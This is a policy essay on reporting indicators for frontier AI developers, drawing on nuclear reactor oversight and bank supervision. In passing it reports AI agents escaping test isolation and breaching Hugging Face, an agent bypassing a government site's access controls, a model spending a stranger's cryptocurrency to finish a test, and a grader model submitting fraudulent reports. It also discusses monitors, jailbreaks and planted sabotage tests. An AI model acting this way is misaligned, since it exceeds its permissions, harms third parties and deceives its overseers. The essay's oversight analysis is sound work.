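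Withdrawals are the easiest indicator to publish, but restrictions on a single customer can go undisclosed. When Anthropic cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, the public learned of it only from an unnamed source. Developers should include such restrictions in the report too, without the customer's name if necessary.

Publishing the number of known ways around a model's safeguards is much less dangerous than publishing the techniques themselves. Attackers could learn from a high number which company's model is easier to break, but they can also find that out by trying a few prompts. Publishing security figures is riskier, because testing a company's defenses is slow and can get an intruder caught. If a company publicly reported 40 overdue critical fixes, an intruder could learn that its defenses were weak without having to test them.

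### Present practice

California's SB 53 makes developers' plans public but keeps most results confidential. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe what they removed and why. Incident reports, employee reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from public records requests, so the public will get only the anonymized yearly summaries.

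The EU's AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets and other confidential information that developers submit. Under the voluntary Code of Practice, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive details. No public register lists the incidents that developers of general-purpose models report. Most of the public information about OpenAI's filings in 2026 came from the Commission's answers to journalists.

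#### The unpublished White House framework

The US federal government has gone further and withheld the rules themselves. An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government evaluates advanced models before release. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House finished the framework by its early August deadline and decided to show it only to participating companies. The benchmarks for hacking ability are classified, as is the threshold that determines which models the order covers. The Next Web reports that the framework as a whole is not classified. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework is supposed to set the terms for confidentiality and nondisclosure, so outsiders don't know what participating companies are allowed to say about their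 own tests.

Twenty-eight organizations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked the president in a September 9 letter to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026). They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. They also argued that Congress needs to read the framework before writing its own law.

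The White House has not published the AI evaluation framework, as far as is known. A lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records in September, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that nobody outside the process could answer, including which models the framework covers. In early November, the administration declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

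The NRC does the reverse for security, withholding a plant's security figure but publishing the threshold, so that people at least know what "green" means. Secret rules are harder to justify than secret results, because a developer can't prepare for a threshold it hasn't seen, and voters can't judge whether it is sensible. The case for classifying the tests is stronger, because if the tests were public, a developer could train its model to do well on them and an attacker could learn which abilities the government fears. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests classifying the tests but publishing the rule, based on computing power or capability, for which models must take them.

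### Between full publication and secrecy

#### Industry totals

The simplest compromise is to give the regulator every company's figures and the public only the total. The NRC publishes its yearly security results this way. Because there are dozens of plants, someone who knows one plant's result can learn almost nothing about any other from the total.

With six developers, a total hides very little. Suppose they report 100 serious jailbreaks in a quarter, of which Company A had 70, Company B had 20 and the other four had 10 between them. B can subtract its own 20 and conclude that A had at most 80. If B also knows that the other four are small, it has a good estimate of A's figure. And if every company except A publishes its own number, anyone can work out A's exactly:

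A's figure = industry total − sum of the published figures = 100 − 30 = 70

Statistical agencies often withhold a total when one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure this closely. An AI regulator that followed the same practice would have to withhold many of its totals.

Removing names from descriptions doesn't help much either. If California's yearly summary mentioned an AI agent that broke into a foreign government's health statistics portal, anyone who followed the news in 2026 would know it was OpenAI's. Customers and researchers couldn't tell from the total which company had the problem, so the public would lose the ability to compare companies, while rivals could often still work out the comparison. For most indicators, a regulator that oversees so few companies would do better to decide openly whether to name them.

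#### Delayed publication

Delayed publication suits information that is only temporarily dangerous. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. A regulator could take a similar approach to jailbreaks and publish each technique once someone has confirmed the fix.

A rule that delays publication until a flaw is fixed would need a final date, or a company could keep its failures secret by never fixing them. Open-weight models also need a final date, because nobody can repair copies that have already been downloaded, so the flaw might never be fully fixed. For these models, the regulator would have to weigh the benefit of warning users against the risk of helping attackers. It would probably have to publish that the flaw exists and how severe it is, but not how to exploit it.

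A figure is useless if it is published too late. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, so a safeguard figure published a year late would describe a model that many customers had stopped using. A delay of one quarter is probably enough for most counts. The regulator should still get the data immediately, and could brief legislators in confidence. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident.

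#### Colors without numbers

A regulator could also publish each company's color and keep the underlying figure confidential. If the thresholds are public, the color still reveals the range in which the figure falls. Suppose white means that a company took more than 14 days to detect an intrusion, and yellow means more than 30. A white rating then reveals that the company took 15 to 30 days, which is enough to worry a customer but not much help in planning an attack. The NRC's label "greater than green" reveals less, because it covers white, yellow and red findings.

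The public also learns nothing from colors if every company stays green, as every reactor did on security. A company whose security color has just turned yellow may attract attackers before it fixes the problem, so the regulator might delay publishing a bad security color for a quarter.

The regulator should then publish its own response along with the color, such as "extra inspection opened in March, closed in July". Outsiders could then check whether the regulator acted when a company crossed a threshold, which is the main protection against regulatory capture. Publishing the response would reveal almost nothing about the company's defenses.

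## How far the reactor safety categories fit AI risks

The NRC's *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024) explains how staff derived the agency's 17 indicators. They started from the agency's mission, worked out what a plant must do to protect people, and then asked what to measure in each area. The indicators proposed for AI developers weren't derived this way, so a regulator could collect all of them and still have no measure for one of the ways AI could cause a disaster.

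### From first fault to public harm

The NRC spreads its indicators over its seven cornerstones:

| Cornerstone | What the operator must do | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Keep upsets, such as unplanned shutdowns, rare | 3 |
| Mitigating systems | Keep emergency power, cooling and other safety systems ready for an upset | 6 |
| Barrier integrity | Keep radioactive material behind the fuel's metal casing, the cooling system and the containment building | 2 |
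| Emergency preparedness | Be able to carry out the emergency plan | 3 |
| Public radiation safety | Limit releases during routine operation | 1 |
| Occupational radiation safety | Limit workers' exposure during routine operation | 1 |
| Security | Prevent sabotage and the theft of radioactive material | 1 |

The first four categories follow the path of an accident. Something disrupts the reactor's normal operation, one or more safety systems fail to control the disruption, several barriers fail, and the emergency plan is the last protection left for the public. Engineers call these layers of protection defense in depth.

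Each stage also needs its own measure, because serious accidents are too rare to reveal that one stage has weakened. Suppose a plant has two upsets a year, its safety systems fail to control one in 1,000, and its barriers fail in one in ten of those cases. It would then have a serious release about once in 5,000 years. If the safety systems became ten times less reliable, it would have one about every 500 years, and would probably still run for decades without an accident.

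Three "cross-cutting" areas affect all seven cornerstones: human performance, the operator's ability to find and fix its own problems, and a safety-conscious work environment. None has an indicator. The NRC assumed that a poor environment for raising concerns would eventually push other indicators over their thresholds or come up in inspections.

After Davis-Besse, the agency began notifying operators when inspection findings raised significant concern about one of these areas. In 2014 its staff concluded that such notices had not preceded declines in performance and weren't worth the resources they took. According to Safford, the commissioners simplified the system in January 2026, so inspectors now link a finding to one of the three areas without naming a narrower cause. Given the 2014 conclusion, an AI regulator should be wary of treating a culture score as an early warning, although that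 review tested the NRC's way of labeling findings rather than culture itself.

### The same path at an AI developer

Nobody appears to have published a mapping of the cornerstones onto frontier AI, so these matches are tentative:

| Cornerstone | AI counterpart | Possible indicator | Who collects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Attempted misuse and unintended actions by models | Unintended actions per million agent runs | OpenAI, for some of its internal use |
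| Mitigating systems | Refusals, classifiers and monitoring of agents | Share of harmful requests or actions that get through | Developers and outside testers, by different methods |
| Barrier integrity | Isolation of test environments and protection of weights | Escapes per thousand test runs, and standing access to weights | No common count |
| Emergency preparedness | Practiced ability to withdraw a model and warn victims | Time taken in drills | Nobody, as far as is publicly known |
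| Public radiation safety | Everyday harm to users | None among the main proposals | Nobody, on a common basis |
| Occupational radiation safety | Harm to people who review disturbing material | None among the main proposals | Nobody, on a common basis |
| Security | Defense against thieves and insiders | Time to detect an intrusion | Developers, privately |

**Initiating events** need to be split into unauthorized actions by the model and attempts by people to misuse it. A developer can train a model to take fewer unauthorized actions, much as a reactor operator can maintain a pump, but can't stop people from trying to misuse the model. The number of misuse attempts is therefore more useful as the denominator for a safeguard failure rate than as a measure of the developer's performance.

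The closest thing to a rate of unintended actions comes from OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reports about 1,000 moderate alerts, and none at the highest level, in tens of millions of runs over five months. If there were 20 million runs, that would be 50 alerts per million, though many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own planned tests. The figure also covers only coding work, whereas the Hugging Face breach came from an evaluation.

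Other incident counts differ by a factor of more than a thousand. OpenAI's public page listed 19 incidents by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Three weeks earlier, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands. A regulator would have to define what counts as an initiating event before it could use any of these figures as an indicator.

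For misuse, the **mitigating systems** category already has the best measures, which are safeguard failure rates. For unintended actions, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes instructing a model to sabotage research in a test environment and reporting the share of attempts that the company's oversight catches. The paper rates the feasibility of this as low to moderate, because a developer would have to build a realistic copy of its internal systems.

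**Barrier integrity** applies well to the isolation of test environments. In the Hugging Face case, the failures roughly followed the order of the reactor categories. Unauthorized actions came first, an alert didn't stop the tests, and the agents then broke through OpenAI's isolation.

**Emergency preparedness** is the clearest gap a regulator could fill. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes an incident response plan and teams to carry it out, but doesn't mention drills like those at reactors. An AI drill could measure how long staff take to restore an earlier model for every user and to reach the right person at an affected organization. Such a drill might have prepared OpenAI for the Medicare breach, when the company eventually wrote to a general public inbox. A regulator could set a threshold such as restoring the earlier model within four hours in 90% of drills, compared with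 the roughly 24 hours OpenAI took to roll back GPT-4o.

The two radiation cornerstones concern harm during normal operation. The flattering version of GPT-4o fits this category because it affected people who were using the product as intended. A count of model withdrawals would include it only after the harm had occurred, and would omit a similar fault that the company decided to tolerate.

The cross-cutting areas apply more easily to AI. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues in September 2026. A regulator could judge how well such a process works by the delay between an incident and its discovery. The four incidents that OpenAI added to its page in mid-October had all happened in June, and the company learned of three of them only in August or September.

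Human performance needs a broader definition because AI systems now do some of the supervising. In one of OpenAI's cases, a model that the company uses to grade other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings on October 6.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A reactor regulator can put many failures on one scale because most of the harm it tries to prevent comes from radiation. Radiation exposure has a common measure, dose, and the NRC uses the frequencies of core damage and large early releases as proxies for health effects. One of the ROP's founding principles is that crossing an indicator's threshold should have the same safety significance as an inspection finding of the same color.

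AI harms have no such unit. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international incident database, lists the harm as economic or property damage and damage to reputation. It also classes the breach as disruption of critical infrastructure, although Fischer and Presta think the breach caused none of the harms listed in EU law. OpenAI's framework and California's law both measure severe harm in deaths and dollars. Neither is a useful measure of harm in the case of the OpenAI agent that bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A regulator could still give each indicator its own thresholds, but a white result for jailbreaks wouldn't represent the same amount of risk as a white result for escapes.

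#### Opponents that adapt

People may attack reactors too, but the NRC deals with that threat mainly in the security cornerstone, where it defines the attackers a plant must be able to withstand. By 2028, operators will take over running the agency's mock attacks while the agency observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

In AI, attackers target the mitigating systems directly and switch methods when their current one stops working. A pump that passed its tests last quarter will probably work this quarter, but a filter with the same record may fail as soon as someone posts a new jailbreak. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends layered defenses for AI, but warns that these probably won't be enough alone because they focus on accidents and malfunctions.

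Layers can also fail together, a problem that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines for AI safety techniques. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get past all three, but if they all miss the same attacks, 10% do. Many AI safeguards are AI models with similar training, whereas a reactor's fuel casing and containment building are very different objects. In the hospital data case, the automated grader didn't consistently mark the agent's behavior as a problem. Developers should therefore report how often attacks get through the whole set of safeguards, as well as each layer's failure rate.

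#### Missing stages and distant victims

Some routes to harm skip stages of the reactor sequence. A jailbreak can give a user dangerous help while the weights stay secure. Someone who steals the weights bypasses the mitigating systems. For a model with open weights, the last two stages hardly exist, because the developer has removed the barrier and can't recall the copies.

Location causes a further problem. A reactor accident starts at a licensed site, where the operator collects the data and NRC inspectors work. The emergency preparedness cornerstone doesn't cover the response outside the site, which is the responsibility of the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

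Harm from AI often happens in a customer's or a stranger's systems, where no agency has a similar standing role. In June 2026 an OpenAI model found somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet online and made a payment from it to complete a test. OpenAI had a record of what the model did, and discovered the payment in September. But if a customer runs the agent and the developer keeps no data, only the customer or the victim may be able to report the harm.

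### Starting from the developers' risk categories

The mapping can also run from the dangers that developers track to the indicators available for each. OpenAI's framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It includes AI self-improvement under loss of control, while Anthropic has a separate threshold for automated research.

| Risk domain | Signs of rising danger | Signs that protection works | Main gap |
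|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Capability tests | Refusal rates, hours to a jailbreak | What people do with the help they get |
| Cyberattacks | Capability tests, incident counts | The same, plus jailbreak severity | Damage to victims of customers' misuse |
| Loss of control | Unauthorized actions per agent run | Share of agent activity reviewed, planted sabotage caught | An agreed definition of an incident |
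| Automated AI research | Speed-up in AI progress | Share of agent activity reviewed | Any measure of the ability to slow down |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | Everything |

None of the main proposals includes an indicator for harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Such monitoring would suit periodic reporting. For example, a company could report how many influence campaigns it shut down each quarter.

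Biological and cyber risks have the most indicators, but a regulator may still struggle to say when a model has become too dangerous. After the Hugging Face breach, Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought the models had crossed the "critical" threshold for hacking on a plain reading of OpenAI's policy. The threshold was open to dispute because it required exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI says developers can't fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting, so a regulator would probably need results from government tests.

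OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Chan and colleagues suggest counting how often AI systems try to subvert real research, for instance by sabotaging experiments or hiding misbehavior. Companies would first have to agree on what counts as subversion and build systems to detect it.

Automated research has attracted more reporting proposals:

- Chan and colleagues want governments to develop confidential reporting of figures such as computing's share of research spending and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions.
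- ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require confidential filings every quarter, and within four business days of a material change.
- IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends a risk report, with key indicators, whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

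These indicators would show a regulator how fast research is moving and how closely people supervise it. The later reactor stages have no obvious equivalent, because a company can't contain or withdraw an algorithmic discovery once its staff know about it. The closest equivalent to an emergency drill would be a practice pause, in which a developer stops its research agents and reports how long that took and which systems kept running.

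### The scholarly debate on nuclear comparisons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four groups. Three deal mostly with the early atomic age, military strategy and international institutions. The fourth, which is relatively new, covers domestic safety regulation, including the NRC.

Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. Software is also harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead its development, experts disagree about the dangers, and the technology changes quickly. Hatz adds, drawing on Sastry and colleagues, who study the control of computing power, that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

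Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that even a loose comparison can supply concepts, warn against policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The works on domestic regulation go further and recommend adapting actual nuclear practices, such as a single outside oversight body and risk thresholds set in advance. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic, which may be partly because she included only works that used the nuclear case to make recommendations for AI. She cites several critics separately.

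*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. A common criticism of nuclear analogies is that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, have centralized control, clear physical constraints and discrete disasters. The paper responds that it compares AI with power plants, not weapons. This response is only partly convincing, because reactors also have clear physical limits and discrete accidents, which is much of the reason the NRC can calculate their risk.

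*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) borrows in a more limited way. It ranks protections by how effectively they reduce risk, as industries such as nuclear power do. But it can make less use of existing standards because AI protections are so specific to AI.

When the NRC prepared to oversee the AP1000, a newer reactor with passive safety systems, it kept the overall structure but decided that the five indicators based on the risk from particular safety systems should not apply. In 2026 King found that the seven cornerstones were still valid, but based that judgment on the designs of the current fleet. The agency developed a separate oversight program for advanced reactors. If a new reactor design could make 5 of 17 indicators unsuitable, an AI regulator should expect to write nearly all of its own, even if it starts from the NRC's categories.

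## Which indicators pass the three tests

A regulator that writes its own list of indicators still has to choose among figures developers could realistically report. The table applies the three tests to each group of figures.

| Indicator | Routine collection | Comparison across firms | Response threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scores | Partly. A score changes little until the next model | Only with the same tools, attempts and computing budget | Yes, but each benchmark works about once |
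| Safeguard failure | Yes. Developers already test before major releases | Not yet. Test sets and definitions of harm differ | Yes for severe jailbreaks, not yet for failure rates |
| Deployment reversals | Yes. A developer always knows when it has made one | No. Companies can split or merge updates, and governments order some reversals | Not for the count, but yes for the time to a fix |
| Serious incidents and near misses | Partly. A developer can report only what it notices | Not yet. The Hugging Face breach could count as 0, 1 or 700 | Yes. One break-in can trigger an investigation |
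| Reporting delay | Yes. It needs only dates | Yes, with a common starting point | Yes. State laws already set limits of 72 hours or 15 days |
| Security incidents | Partly. The best intruders escape notice | Poor for break-ins, better for overdue fixes | Yes for overdue fixes and detection time |
| Internal-use measures | Yes for the share of agent activity that people review, no for the speed-up in research | Not yet. Companies define actions and baselines differently | Yes for review, but only a mild one for the speed-up |
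| Employee concerns | Yes. California's law already requires most of the records | No. Workplace cultures differ too much | Not for the count, but yes for overdue cases and restrictive exit terms |

Only reporting delay passes all three tests, and only if every developer measures it from the same starting point. Some narrower figures do nearly as well, including overdue security fixes, the age of open exceptions to access rules, and the share of employee concerns resolved on time. All of these measure how long a company takes to do something it has already agreed or been told to do, so the company has the dates and the deadline can serve as the threshold. Counts of bad events do worse, mainly because companies notice and count them differently.

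An indicator can pass these tests and still be of limited use. When the NRC chose its reactor indicators, it also wanted them to encourage the right behavior and to leave enough time to correct a problem before it endangered the public. Reporting delay does poorly on the last criterion because it can be measured only after something has gone wrong.

### What the figures measure

Some of these figures describe a company's conduct, such as reporting delay, overdue fixes, restrictive exit terms and the share of agent activity that people review. Managers can change these within a few months, so a regulator can fairly hold a company to a limit on each.

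Capability scores and the speed-up in research mostly describe the state of the technology. Campos and colleagues also want developers to watch for changes outside the company, such as new tools that make existing models more capable. When one of these indicators rises, every developer may need stronger protections, even if none has done anything wrong.

Safeguard failures and incidents depend on both the developer's safeguards and the attackers' techniques. If a filter's failure rate doubles, the developer may have weakened the filter, or attackers may have found a better technique. The developer can help distinguish between these explanations by rerunning last quarter's attacks. If the filter still blocks the ones it blocked then, the attackers have probably improved.

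A company that puts less effort into finding risks will report lower capability scores and fewer incidents, near misses, intrusions, jailbreaks and employee concerns. A few figures look worse when a company cuts its monitoring, because people review a smaller share of agent activity and catch fewer of the violations that testers plant, and outsiders find more of the company's incidents first. A regulator should pair every count of bad events with one of these figures.

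Agent incidents have the most usable denominator, the number of agent runs, which a developer can take from its logs. A regulator can divide jailbreaks by the number of attempts or the hours attackers spent, and can measure access to model weights in account-hours. Model reversals have no good denominator. Neither do break-ins by outsiders, because nobody knows how many intruders tried.

The regulator depends heavily on what developers disclose about their internal use of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists some of the most informative signs that AI is automating research: the pace of experiments, the pattern of failures, and the share of code or experiment design that AI agents produce. All of these are proprietary. The report suggests adding a standardized figure, such as the share of a fixed set of research-engineering tasks that agents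 can complete.

### Three kinds of threshold

Choosing an indicator is easier than choosing its threshold. Stelling and colleagues scored one developer's safety framework at 15% for its key risk indicators, partly because the framework described benchmarks without setting thresholds. An AI regulator could borrow three kinds of threshold from the NRC.

#### A line from past performance

The NRC set most of its first thresholds so that about 95% of plants stayed green. Six AI developers reporting quarterly would provide only 24 values a year for each indicator. Five percent of 24 is about one, so a single bad quarter at one company could set the threshold for everyone. The 24 values wouldn't be independent either, because a company's figures for consecutive quarters come from much the same systems.

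This method also assumes that normal performance is good enough. The NRC could check that assumption against its risk models. The assumption looks doubtful for AI safeguards, since the British government's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. A regulator that set its threshold to rate most developers green would be accepting safeguards with that weakness.

Once the regulator had two or three years of figures, past performance would be a suitable benchmark for overdue security fixes, the share of agent activity that people review, and the share of employee concerns resolved on time. For the number of employee concerns, the regulator could use each company's own history.

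#### A line from a risk model

A threshold derived from a risk model would be better, because the regulator would know roughly how much harm it represented. This kind of threshold would suit capability scores and safeguard failure rates, which correspond to the two factors in SaferAI's basic calculation. It might also suit the number of people with access to model weights.

Nobody can draw such a line reliably yet. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the methods used for reactors assume engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose model working in open-ended settings. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts.

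Most current risk models also treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. A model with 5 inputs has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with 10 inputs has 45, so adding inputs gives researchers many more relationships to estimate or ignore.

Better incident records may not solve the problem either. To calculate how much AI adds to the damage from hacking, researchers need to know how much damage hackers would do without it. Jackson and colleagues expect that baseline to become harder to observe as attackers adopt AI. They think researchers may eventually have to run trials with recruited participants to measure the difference.

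Detection time for stolen weights is a partial exception, because the cap on outgoing data gives the regulator an upper limit.

#### A single-event trigger

The NRC's indicator for emergency facilities comes close to a single-event trigger. It turns white if a plant loses an important emergency function for more than 168 hours (one week) without putting a substitute in place. Three such losses in a quarter turn it yellow. NRC staff chose these numbers by professional judgment.

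An AI regulator could use this kind of threshold most widely today because it doesn't need a long history, an exposure figure or a risk model. It suits serious incidents, late reports, severe jailbreaks, thefts of weights and confirmed retaliation against employees. It can also work for capability scores, when a model first crosses a threshold, and for reversals that take too long.

The drawbacks are that the response comes after the event and that the regulator has to define the event precisely. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026) makes the nuclear industry's case for dropping the indicator for scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) with complications. Since 2022, four of the eight formal questions about how to count reactor indicators have concerned this one, because operators have to decide which shutdowns count as complicated. The industry has an interest in reporting less,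 but there are real disputes about what to count.

An AI regulator should expect similar trouble with any definition that depends on severity. A definition such as "an agent entered an outside system without permission" would probably cause fewer disputes than California's requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk".

### An invented quarterly return

Suppose that a fictional developer, Larkfield, files six figures. The thresholds are also invented.

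| Figure | Previous quarter | This quarter | Regulator asks questions if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got through on a common test set | 40 of 2,000 (2.0%) | 36 of 2,000 (1.8%) | No threshold yet |
| Agent escapes from test environments | 12 in 4 million runs (3.0 per million) | 12 in 6 million runs (2.0 per million) | No threshold yet |
| Planted escapes that monitoring caught | 45 of 50 (90%) | 31 of 50 (62%) | Below 80% |
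| Longest delay in reporting an incident | 2 days | 11 days | Over 3 days |
| Critical security fixes past their deadline | 6 | 5 | Over 10 |
| Safety concerns that employees raised | 12 | 4 | The number falls by more than half |

At first glance, Larkfield has become safer. Fewer harmful requests got through, and the escape rate fell by a third. But a difference of four requests in 2,000 could easily be chance, and Larkfield can count only the escapes it notices. If its monitoring catches real escapes as often as planted ones, then:

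estimated escapes per million runs = escapes found ÷ share of planted escapes caught ÷ millions of runs

That is 12 ÷ 0.90 ÷ 4 ≈ 3.3 for the previous quarter and 12 ÷ 0.62 ÷ 6 ≈ 3.2 for this quarter, so the apparent improvement almost disappears.

The regulator can conclude that Larkfield reported at least one incident late. If the planted escapes were equally hard to catch in both quarters, it can also conclude that the company's monitoring has probably got worse, because a drop from 45 to 31 is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

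Chan and colleagues argue that measures of internal AI use are most informative in combination, and that is true here. Larkfield ran 50% more agents while its monitoring declined, so the regulator should ask whether the monitoring team grew too. It should also request the company's list of actions agents may take without human approval, to see whether it has become longer.

The fall in employee concerns also needs an explanation. If Larkfield normally averages 12 concerns a quarter and they arrive independently, it would get four or fewer in less than 1% of quarters. The company may have fixed the problems employees raised, or the people who complained may have left. The regulator would have to interview staff to find out.

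The regulator can't tell from the return whether Larkfield is more dangerous than a rival, or even than it was three months ago. None of the six figures measures what Larkfield's newest model can do, and the regulator can't convert any of them into a probability of disaster.

A return with no crossed thresholds would also be weak evidence of safety. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor had only green results in the first quarter of 2002, and the NRC believed it was the top-performing reactor in the Midwest. That same quarter, Davis-Besse began a shutdown that lasted more than two years.

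### The case for supervisors

In the Larkfield example, the regulator learns most of what it needs from the follow-up questions. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would build the whole system around such questions. GovAI published the post, but the views are his own.

Wills proposes a law that would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they accept supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at every level, much as bank supervisors do. They might begin by sharing good practices between companies. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

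The great advantage of supervisors is that they can notice things nobody thought to measure. A quarterly report for April to June 2026 would have reached a regulator in July at the earliest, and OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers on July 11. A supervisor who attended OpenAI's incident meetings in early July could have asked about the June 27 alert and what other teams had seen.

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that companies can game predictable reports more easily than open-ended requests for information. It also argues that AI needs flexible supervision even more than banking and nuclear power do, because the field has no agreed measure of risk.

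Supervisors would still use indicators, but mainly to decide where to look. Wills would start with regular reports from developers. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and according to the essay, supervisory staff spend most of their time reviewing these reports.

Supervision also takes a lot of people. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size for six AI developers would total 90 to 120 people, far more than New York's new office is likely to have.

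Wills acknowledges that supervisors may defer too much to the companies, use their discretion arbitrarily, or attract hackers because of the secrets they hold. His full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision only where the goal is important enough to justify those risks and no other approach can achieve it, and he thinks frontier AI meets both conditions.

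#### Silicon Valley Bank and the value of a fixed threshold

Discretion also lets supervisors wait too long. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after its supervisors had identified risks there. The Federal Reserve later concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems in time. One reason it gave was that they emphasized consensus and kept gathering evidence while the bank deteriorated.

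In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, argues that supervision is prone to such failures even when an agency's leaders want it to be strong. He notes that these leaders have trouble monitoring their own supervisors. Congress has also never specified how safe supervision should make banks, so it is often hard to tell what supervisors should have done.

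Routinely reported numbers with fixed thresholds make that kind of neglect visible. If Larkfield reports an 11-day delay against a 3-day limit and the regulator doesn't ask about it for six months, a legislator or auditor with access to the record can point to the date when the regulator should have acted. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance requiring supervisors to assess both forward-looking risks and relevant financial indicators.

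More figures alone might not have saved the bank, because its supervisors already knew about some of the problems. A threshold that required them to act would have been more useful. But companies can satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose. Tarullo points out that regulators can't measure a bank's risk of failure directly, so they limit it through substitutes such as how much capital it holds. He thinks the distinctive job of supervisors is to find activities that get around those limits.

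ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* therefore proposes combining the confidential quarterly filings on automated research with a standing oversight team, similar to those at the Federal Reserve, that would examine each company's safety practices. The filings would rely mainly on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous research. Companies' own estimates could only supplement these figures.

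Gaming would remain a problem under any of these systems, and redefining an indicator may not remove the incentive. The NRC rejected replacement scram indicators that would still have given operators a reason to avoid a necessary manual scram, according to its *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002). ARI would penalize knowingly false filings, but protect companies that correct honest errors and never punish a company merely for a truthful disclosure. A regulator could also plant test violations without warning, so that a company could improve its score only by monitoring its agents better.
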